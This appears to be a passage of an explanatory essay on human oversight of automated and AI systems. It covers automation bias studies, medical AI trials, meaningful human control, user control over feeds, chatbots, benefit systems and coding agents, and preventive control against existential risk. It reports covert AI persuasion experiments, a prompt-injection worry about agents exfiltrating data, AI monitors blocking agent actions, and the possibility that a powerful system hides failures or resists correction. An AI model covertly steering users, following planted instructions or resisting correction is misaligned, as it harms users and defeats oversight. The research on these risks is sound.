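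Watching the machine is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively monitor a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't ensure that she pays attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator, she cannot check those decisions as they happen.

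Automatic control can also hide a fault until it is too late to correct. Suppose the heated room from earlier, with its 2-kilowatt heater and 10 °C outdoors, develops a draught that slowly doubles its heat loss. The thermostat ends up running the heater all the time instead of half the time, and the room stays at 20 °C. Someone who watches only the temperature will see nothing wrong until the heater has no spare power. Someone feeding a stove by hand would have noticed that they were burning twice as much wood.

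Bainbridge recommended that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator, and that automatic systems should fail obviously. If a failure unfolds in seconds, a person cannot react in time, so the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She added that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

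The argument explains why people may supervise badly, but automation can still improve the overall result. A machine that prevents a hundred accidents is worth having even if its inattentive supervisor then fails to prevent two. Anyone deciding whether to automate needs to know both how often people miss the machine's errors and how well the person and machine perform together.

### Following the machine when it is wrong

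Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its lack of output, even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both the bias and the overall result. Eighty students did tasks modelled on flying an airliner. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

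Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. They did this even though they underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses compared with 83.7. They got 83.0 of the 88 ordinary events right, while the others got 71.9. By subtraction, they got only about 5.6 of the 12 exceptional events right, compared with 11.8 for the others. The aid therefore prevented about 11 mistakes and caused about six. That is a net benefit if all mistakes are equally harmful. But if a mistake in an exceptional event does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as one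 in an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid. In a real cockpit, the difference in harm could be far larger.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events. This is understandable, because people have no instruction to check when the automation announces nothing.

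Professionals are also susceptible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

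In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, experience gave more protection. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI. Only nine readers took part, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune. But if experience protects people, automation that deprives beginners of experience will make the next generation of supervisors more prone to automation bias.

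Chatbots can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Doctors given advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%, while those given error-free advice averaged 84.9%. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may exist because the first group lacked good advice in those three cases, rather than because bad advice misled them.

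*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a similar trial with 72 doctors. Half of them were told how accurate the chatbot was on a standard test. For each case, they also saw a traffic light whose colour depended on how accurate three other language models rated the chatbot's advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The method is promising because it directs attention to the doubtful cases, but it will not help with errors that all the models share.

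Because researchers planted many more errors in these medical experiments than a usable product would make, the results cannot show whether an AI system does more good than harm in ordinary use. They do measure how people respond to errors. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but if Bainbridge is right, people would find each one harder to catch.

### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Unlike automation bias, which appears while the machine is running, skill loss appears when someone switches it off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for skill loss among doctors who search the bowel with a camera. The doctors' work is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced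 an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others.

Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after clinics introduced AI. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

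This is a large drop for such a short time, but AI may not have caused it. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so they could take more patients from the waiting list. The patients may have differed in ways that the records don't show, and busier doctors may have searched more quickly. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

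Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier figure. A severe loss of skill could explain this, but so could a change in patients or workload that affected every examination. Or the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention on days when no marks appeared on the screen.

Another study found no such loss. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. The doctors did not get worse at examinations without AI, and those who started with high detection rates got better. This study also has weaknesses, since it covered a single centre and the team included developers of the AI system. Together, the two studies make skill loss from AI assistance a reasonable concern but not an established effect.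 Neither fully tests Bainbridge's argument, because these doctors still carried out every examination themselves.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that a person and a machine can work well together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. With AI, according to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, the system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

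Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. Gommers and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. Earlier results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

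These results are compatible with the experiments on automation bias. The radiologists may well have followed some wrong suggestions, as the students did, and still have gained more from the correct ones. The Swedish trial measured how well radiologists did with AI, while the Polish study measured how well doctors did without it. The Swedish trial did not test whether the radiologists would read scans less accurately if the system broke down after five years.

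Still, several features of the task probably helped. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the people checking the machine kept practising the skill they needed to check it. The image stays still, and a radiologist who is unsure can look at it again or ask for more tests. The AI also helped to pick out the cases most likely to be cancer, which got a second reader. Bainbridge's operator, by contrast, gets little practice, often has to act within minutes or seconds, and cannot tell beforehand which moment will need her attention. The person behind the wheel of a self-driving test car is in much the same position.

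### Meaningful human control

When an automated system harms someone, it can be hard to say who was in control. The demand for "meaningful human control" arose in the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control but lacked a detailed account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, arguing that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but lacks the information and options to control it.

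They built on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions that an automated system must meet:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
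- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and appreciates their own responsibility for what it does.

Tracing is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, which are cases where a system does harm and nobody had enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) explains that tracking requires a system's behaviour to be able to change along with people's reasons, which it can do to a higher or lower degree. It is not enough for the system to happen to do what people want. The chauffeur who would ignore a request to stop does badly on tracking, because a new reason would not change what he does.

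### A crash and the two conditions

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Everyone involved had reason to want a car that does not hit people, but in the 5.6 seconds after the sensors detected Herzberg, the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The car therefore did not respond to the strongest possible reason to brake, which was a failure of tracking regardless of what people at Uber intended.

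The tracing condition is less clear. The test driver in the car could share responsibility with the engineers, Uber and the legislators who had allowed such cars on the road. Kozlovski argues that naming the driver or an engineer as responsible would not be enough to satisfy the condition, because that person also needs suitable physical and mental training and a system that makes it feasible to act on the responsibility.

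A person can sit behind the wheel without being in control. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h when someone steps into its path 93 metres ahead, 5.6 seconds away. An ordinary driver who sees the pedestrian at once and takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop in about 45 metres. A test driver has to let the car drive itself, so she must also judge whether it is about to brake. If she waits 3.5 seconds before starting to react, she will have ten metres left for braking and will hit the pedestrian at about 42 km/h. To stop in time, she has to decide within about 2.9 seconds that the car is not going to brake, even though it may have braked correctly every time for hours.

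These figures show that having a brake pedal within reach is not enough for control, though they do not establish how much blame the driver in Tempe deserved. Kozlovski also distinguishes deserving blame from being able to explain a decision, and the two can apply to different people. A test driver may deserve blame for looking away, but only the engineers could explain why the software failed to recognise a pedestrian.

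People can also have control over a car that nobody is driving. Imagine a driverless car that slows down for anything in its path that it cannot classify, so that its behaviour reflects the reason for protecting people even when it fails to recognise them. An engineer at the company knows that the car's sensors work badly in heavy rain. She has the authority to keep the cars off the road then, and accepts that she is accountable if she doesn't. This arrangement meets both conditions reasonably well, although she may be 50 kilometres away and never steers.

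### Objections and attempts at a test

Tiebosch summarises the view of some critics that a machine can gain autonomy only by reducing human control. The engineer's case partly counters this view. She no longer controls the steering, but she still decides where and when the cars drive. However, she cannot correct a mistake as it happens, so her control depends on how well she has foreseen what might go wrong.

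Vagueness is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply the conditions. Kozlovski notes that the framework deliberately leaves open how well the responsible person must understand the system, so that it can fit different uses. Knowing how a car usually behaves might be enough, or the person might need expert knowledge of the software. This flexibility suits designers, but it would also let a company claim that a one-hour course provides enough understanding. The framework also leaves open whose reasons count. A passenger may want to get home quickly for a football match, while pedestrians want the car to go slowly.

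Taken literally, the conditions are also very demanding, because a system would have to identify every relevant reason, weigh them all and act on the result. Kozlovski regards this as a form of the alignment problem. No human driver meets this standard either. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, adds that designers cannot know every relevant detail in advance, and questions whether they should answer for what users do with a system that invited but did not force them to act. The objection that the conditions are too demanding is much weaker if tracking is a matter of degree, since a system can then respond well enough to the reasons that matter most, though someone still has to decide what counts as well enough.

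Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons sometimes don't favour a single option. Suppose one job applicant has more experience, another has more original ideas, and neither is better overall. A hiring program could recommend either one without ignoring any reason. Tracking therefore doesn't determine which one it should recommend, and a manager who has to justify the choice may have no decisive reason to offer.

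*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, is the most concrete attempt to make tracking usable. It studies cars that switch between human and automated driving. As Tiebosch explains, it places reasons on a scale from immediate ones, such as wanting to lock a door, to distant ones, such as not wanting a burglary. It then offers designers two example rules. The system should act on an immediate reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distant one, and it should act on the most immediate reason that passes this test. A car that follows these rules would not stop dead on a motorway at a passenger's request, because her wish to stop conflicts with her wish to stay alive. An engineer could test for this behaviour. But the rules work only if the car identifies the distant reasons correctly. For example, a car that treats getting home as her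 overriding aim will keep driving there even if she changes her mind.

Kuilman wants to improve tracing by adding normative conditions, which specify who ought to be responsible as well as who caused or knew what. Kuilman also wants people to be able to contest how a system works. These changes would help decide whom to hold responsible, but would not show whether that person could have prevented the harm.

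The experiments on automation bias suggest a more direct test. A company could plant known errors in a system's output during normal work and count how many the responsible person catches in time. The students in the NASA experiment did badly by this measure, since they resisted only about a third of the wrong instructions. A good score would be evidence of control, but only over the kinds of error the testers had thought of. Bainbridge described the same limit in simulators, which cannot reproduce unknown faults.

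## Control over everyday AI services

Most people who use an AI service neither built it nor supervise it. As with the driverless taxi, several parties share control: the user, the provider that makes the system, the business or public agency that deploys it, and the state. How much control each has depends on who sets the goal, who can see what happens, who can intervene, and who can leave or appeal. These arrangements differ a good deal between four familiar kinds of service.

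| | Recommendation feed | Chatbot | Decision on a loan or benefit | Agent acting for a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sets the goal** | Mainly the provider | The user, within instructions from the provider or a business | The lender or agency, within the law | The user |
| **Sees what happens** | The provider; the user sees only the results | The user sees the answers but usually not the instructions | The lender or agency; the applicant sees the outcome and perhaps some reasons | The user, if she reads the record |
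| **Can intervene** | The provider at any time; the user through settings | The provider and the business; the user by rephrasing or objecting | Staff with authority to change the decision | The user and the provider's automatic checks |
| **Can leave or appeal** | The user can leave | The user can leave | The applicant can appeal but often has nowhere else to go | The user can stop the agent but cannot always undo its actions |

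### Recommendation feeds

A feed such as YouTube's home page or TikTok's For You page ranks videos by predictions about each user. The company decides the goal of the ranking. Users influence the ranking with explicit signals, such as pressing a "Not interested" button, and implicit ones, such as how long they watch. The interview study *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) identified six explicit behaviours, nine implicit ones that people use on purpose, and 13 that they don't intend as signals. Unintended signals give users influence over the feed but not control, because the resulting changes don't serve any goal the users have.

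The first large test of the explicit signals was Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected data from 22,722 volunteers about their use of YouTube. According to Engadget, the most effective of four controls, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, the dislike button 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. Many of the people Mozilla surveyed believed that the controls changed nothing, and some watched videos while logged out so that YouTube would not count them.

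A more recent audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found that TikTok's "Not interested" button works much better, though the platform and the measure were different. The researchers ran the TikTok app on simulated phones. They gave an account an interest in cooking by searching for cooking videos, watching 25 of them, and then watching every cooking video that appeared among the next 200 in the feed. They then copied its viewing history to new accounts and had those accounts respond to cooking videos in different ways. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share for an account with no interest in cooking.

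The effect did not always last. In a further phase, some of the accounts that had rejected a topic started watching it again, while others kept rejecting it. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, the topic came back in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. Among those that had used the button, it came back in two runs for cooking, two for fitness and one for sports betting. A feed should respond to renewed interest to some extent, since people change their minds, but someone who watches a betting video may be giving in to a habit she is trying to break. A feed that goes by what she watches will treat the two cases alike, so her momentary behaviour can override the goal she set earlier.

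The simulated accounts also used the button more persistently than real people do. TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press on the video, and Kaplan and colleagues note that many users may not know about it. On YouTube, *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found from Mozilla's data that 60% of users gave negative feedback on at most one in every 1,000 videos they saw. These users had volunteered for a study of unwanted recommendations, so ordinary users probably give feedback even less often. Even if a control works with constant use, it may do little for people who rarely use it.

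Safety settings for children have similar problems. *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, a report featured by the Social Science Research Council, tested 86 advertised features on four platforms and counted 51 as failures, including features that a child could not realistically find as well as those that did not work. A separate test of Instagram's accounts for teenagers, which the campaign group Fairplay (2025) helped to publish, rated 64% of the safety tools ineffective and found that 17% worked as described. Meta, which owns Instagram, told TribLive that the report misrepresents its efforts. Both campaigners and Meta have an interest in how the tools are rated, but outsiders can repeat tests like these.

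### Settings that do nothing

A company has little reason to make a setting work if its presence alone satisfies people. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found in *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings* that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. Users often blamed themselves when the results were not what they expected.

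A later test found a much weaker effect on satisfaction. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) showed 762 people a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had an identical-looking slider that showed a random selection. In the original experiment, a fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new one, the largest difference between any two groups was an estimated 0.13 points. One reason is that fewer than a third of the people who had a slider used it. Those who did felt slightly more in control, while those who only saw it showed no measurable gain. Follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users also found a small effect.

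A fake setting does little even for users' satisfaction, so companies have less to gain from one than the first study implied. To find out whether a setting works, auditors have to compare feeds with and without it, as both Mozilla and Kaplan and colleagues did.

Some changes to a feed give users a decision they did not have before. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) found that people felt more agency on TikTok when they had to start each video themselves than when videos played automatically. They did have more control, because they decided each time whether to go on. Instagram has gone further towards letting users state their goals. According to Net Influencer, its "Your Algorithm" tool, which appeared in December 2025, lets people add and remove interests, change how often certain topics appear, and reset their recommendations. The outlet's founder, Nii Ahene, dismisses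 it as a way of "offloading liability". An audit with copied accounts could show whether the tool works, but not Instagram's motives for offering it.

EU law gives users some rights over feeds. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must explain in their terms of service the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing those factors. If a platform offers several options, it must let users switch between them from the feed itself. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer an option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make this option easier to find on Facebook and Instagram and to stop the apps from automatically switching back to the profiled feed.

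These rights let people opt out of personalisation but not direct it. A user who wants a personal feed with no betting videos can choose between a ranking that serves the company's goal and one that ignores her interests. The European Commission has more control over the largest platforms than she does, because it can demand information from them, require them to reduce risks and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

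### Chatbots and their users' opinions

A chatbot takes instructions from its user, which makes it look easier to control than a feed, but its provider also shapes its behaviour through training. The provider or a business that deploys the chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. On that account, one person inside the company briefly had more control over Grok than its users or management.

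Grok's users could see that something was wrong. A subtler provider might change what people want without their noticing, which would affect control at its first step, setting goals. Whether a change of mind reduces someone's control depends on how it happens. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Someone who adopts a new goal after hearing a good argument is still setting her own goals.

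AI systems are very good at open persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with almost 19,000 conversations, in which AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity. Their advantage came from presenting more information faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and length. This complicates Simon's distinction, because a listener who can check a few reasons may have to take 30 on trust.

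Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of covert persuasion. They built a chatbot service with the features of popular ones, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on a universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally, but only in passing and at most once per conversation. The other participants had a normal chatbot. At the end, some of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

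The eight covert weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from no effect, but the shift on the full three-question scale was just large enough.

Velez and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a lack of opportunity. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered any mention of basic income. The team then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics for conversation, but 40% of the group still never encountered the message. If covert persuasion had no effect on those people, its average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Lack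 of exposure therefore explains less than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and the brevity of the remarks probably explains much of the rest.

The result is reassuring about one common fear, and it agrees with *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world. But the experiment covered only one policy, and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. A provider would have more chances to influence users on subjects they raise themselves, such as which product to buy. When the same team paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and part of the effect remained three weeks later.

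Users can leave a chatbot fairly easily. Participants in the main experiment who already used another chatbot could bring a document in which it summarised their preferences. But being able to leave doesn't protect users from covert steering, because those who don't notice it have no reason to go. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It might not cover a chatbot that slips in a sentence about basic income, since a regulator would struggle to show that a tiny change of opinion significantly harmed anyone. Outside researchers could look for such steering by asking a chatbot the same questions thousands of times, much as auditors do with feeds.

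### Decisions about loans and benefits

Someone who dislikes her feed can close the app, but she cannot take her claim to a competing welfare office if an agency's automated system stops her benefit. She doesn't set the system's goal and can rarely see how it works, so her control depends almost entirely on whether she can appeal.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, state their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

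The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, since a lender could have an employee sign off whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities have said that such token approval doesn't count, and that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole further when it ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract, the court held that a company must explain clearly how it used a person's data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough.

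Australia's "Robodebt" scheme illustrates why people need such rights. From 2015, the government compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with tax office records of their annual income, which it often spread evenly over the year. For example, a woman might have earned 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. The system would spread her 13,000 dollars over the whole year and calculate that she had failed to report 500 dollars in every fortnight on benefits. The government would then demand repayment unless she could prove otherwise, which could require payslips from several years before. In 2020, the government agreed to refund 721 million dollars on 470,000 debts.

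The software worked as designed, and people who received the demands could contest them, but no official checked the assumption before the letters went out. Each appeal corrected the error in only one case, while the same calculation kept producing new debts. Someone with authority over the whole scheme needed to be able to stop it.

The AI Act is meant to put such a person in place before anything goes wrong. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

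These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as systems that decide on credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until the duties start, people applying for credit or benefits have to rely mainly on data protection law and national rules about lending and administration.

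### Agents that ask for permission

An AI agent takes actions on its user's behalf, such as editing files, sending messages or buying things. The user sets the goal, and many agents ask her permission before each action that might do harm. In principle, she has more control over an agent than over any of the other services, but her actual control depends on whether she reads the requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so even careful users could reasonably approve nearly all of them. To test how carefully people check, an outside firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and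 about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

Research on vigilance would predict this decline, and checking also takes a lot of time for each dangerous command caught. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that reading a request takes five seconds. A user then spends about 83 minutes reading for every dangerous command that appears. If she catches 13.6% of them, she spends about ten hours reading for each one she stops. It is unsurprising that 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

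Users pay more attention to some other questions. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Plans are rarer than single commands, and they concern what users want, which users know better than the agent does. But users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure isn't proof that they would spot a dangerous one.

Experienced users of AI agents approve less in advance than new users but interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work by the agent) that the user interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping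 in when necessary. That is plausible, but users who approve nothing beforehand also have more to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or a correction, and the next was that the agent was slow or doing too much. These reasons do not show how often users stop something dangerous.

Most agent actions are not very dangerous. In almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. People were involved in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks, but only 67% in the most complex ones, where oversight probably matters more. These figures come from a language model that classified each action in isolation, and human review may have taken place outside the data it was given.

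In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking for approval by default on most of its plans for individuals and small teams. A second AI system now checks each action and blocks those it rates as too risky. In the test with the planted commands, this system would have blocked 937 of the 1,053. Human approval added almost nothing to the automatic check for this kind of danger, since the testers had refused only six of the commands it let through, which would bring the total to 943.

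The company has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption, and it designed this comparison itself. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, accepted in a blog post that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wanted more corroboration from outsiders. He worried that an agent might follow an instruction to run an ordinary-looking program that secretly sends the user's data elsewhere. An automatic check might not flag the command, but most users wouldn't notice anything wrong either.

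The change also moves some control from the user to the provider. The user still chooses the task, can interrupt, and can add rules about what the agent must never do. But the provider's system now judges most of the steps, and a user who disagrees with its standards has to notice them first. This is a good exchange for users who were approving everything anyway, but those who read each request give up more control. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review important changes to systems in use.

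### Green's objection to oversight rules

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green had warned of this problem in government before agents became common. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee automated decisions. Such policies typically let an agency use an algorithm for important decisions if a person can correct it. Green argued that people mostly cannot do this, so the original danger remains. But the policies reassure the public, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt systems that they should perhaps not use at all. When something goes wrong, the official overseeing the system is blamed instead of the people who bought or built it.

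The planted commands are good evidence for the first part of this argument. In that test, a policy that required human approval for every action by an agent would have missed 86% of the dangers, even though it would have sounded strict. The AI Act's drafters evidently knew about the problem, since the Act mentions automation bias and requires training. But in the experiments for NASA, training did not help people notice what the machine had missed. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

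Human oversight sometimes works. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists who used AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. Green's claim about people's abilities is therefore too general if it covers every task, but his practical proposal still holds. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that the planned oversight works. He also wanted a democratic body to approve the system before it came into use. The Swedish trial provided the kind of experimental evidence he wanted.

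Another reply is that an official who reviews a decision after a complaint is better placed to catch errors than one who watches a stream of outputs. She knows that there may be an error, and the complainant can give her information that the system lacked, such as the months in which he had no work. Green's evidence about inattentive overseers has little bearing on this kind of review. But appeals help only those who complain, and a poor or ill claimant may not have the strength to.

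Defenders of oversight rules can also argue that agencies would use algorithms anyway, and that a weak check is better than none. The testers did stop 143 dangerous commands. This is a fair point as long as the weak check doesn't replace a stronger one, which will depend largely on what regulators accept as proof. If a benefits office can satisfy them by naming a trained official, it has little reason to find out how many wrong decisions that official lets through. Having to publish the results of a test with planted errors would make a useless check much harder to defend.

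## Why an irreversible catastrophe changes what control must achieve

Robodebt ran for years before the Australian government agreed to refund the money. The refunds came late and could not undo all the harm, but there was still a government to stop the scheme and people to repay. Control over everyday services is mostly corrective in this way. Errors come to light, the harm is limited, and someone repairs the system, compensates the victims or withdraws the service. A system that could cause an existential catastrophe needs preventive control, which has to work before the first fatal error because nobody could put things right afterwards.

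In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A harm is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to live with it, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, which means it threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A brutal worldwide regime that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

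No correction could help Elaine Herzberg after the crash in Tempe, but other people could learn from her death. Uber later had to sell its self-driving unit, and its rival Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that poor safety contributed to both failures. Corrective control often comes too late for the first victims and mainly benefits the people who come after them, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to benefit.

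### How the two tasks differ

| | Everyday service | System that could cause an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversibility** | People can usually undo the error or pay for it | Nobody can undo the outcome |
| **Scale** | Some users, or at worst much of a country | Everyone, including future generations |
| **Speed** | Usually slow enough for complaints and investigations | Possibly faster than people can work out what is happening |
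| **Visibility of failure** | Complaints, audits and accidents reveal errors | There may be no warning, or the system may hide it |
| **Ability to opt out** | Users can often leave or appeal | Nobody can leave |
| **Resistance to correction** | The company or agency may resist, but the software does not | The system itself might resist |

Only the first two rows follow from the definition of an existential catastrophe. The other four vary from case to case (a catastrophe could unfold slowly and in plain view, for example), but they matter because they affect whether people get a usable warning. Everyday services can also do badly on some of these points. A benefit claimant cannot opt out, and a chatbot's user may not notice covert steering. People can still control these services by correcting errors after they happen, because society survives the errors and can act on them.

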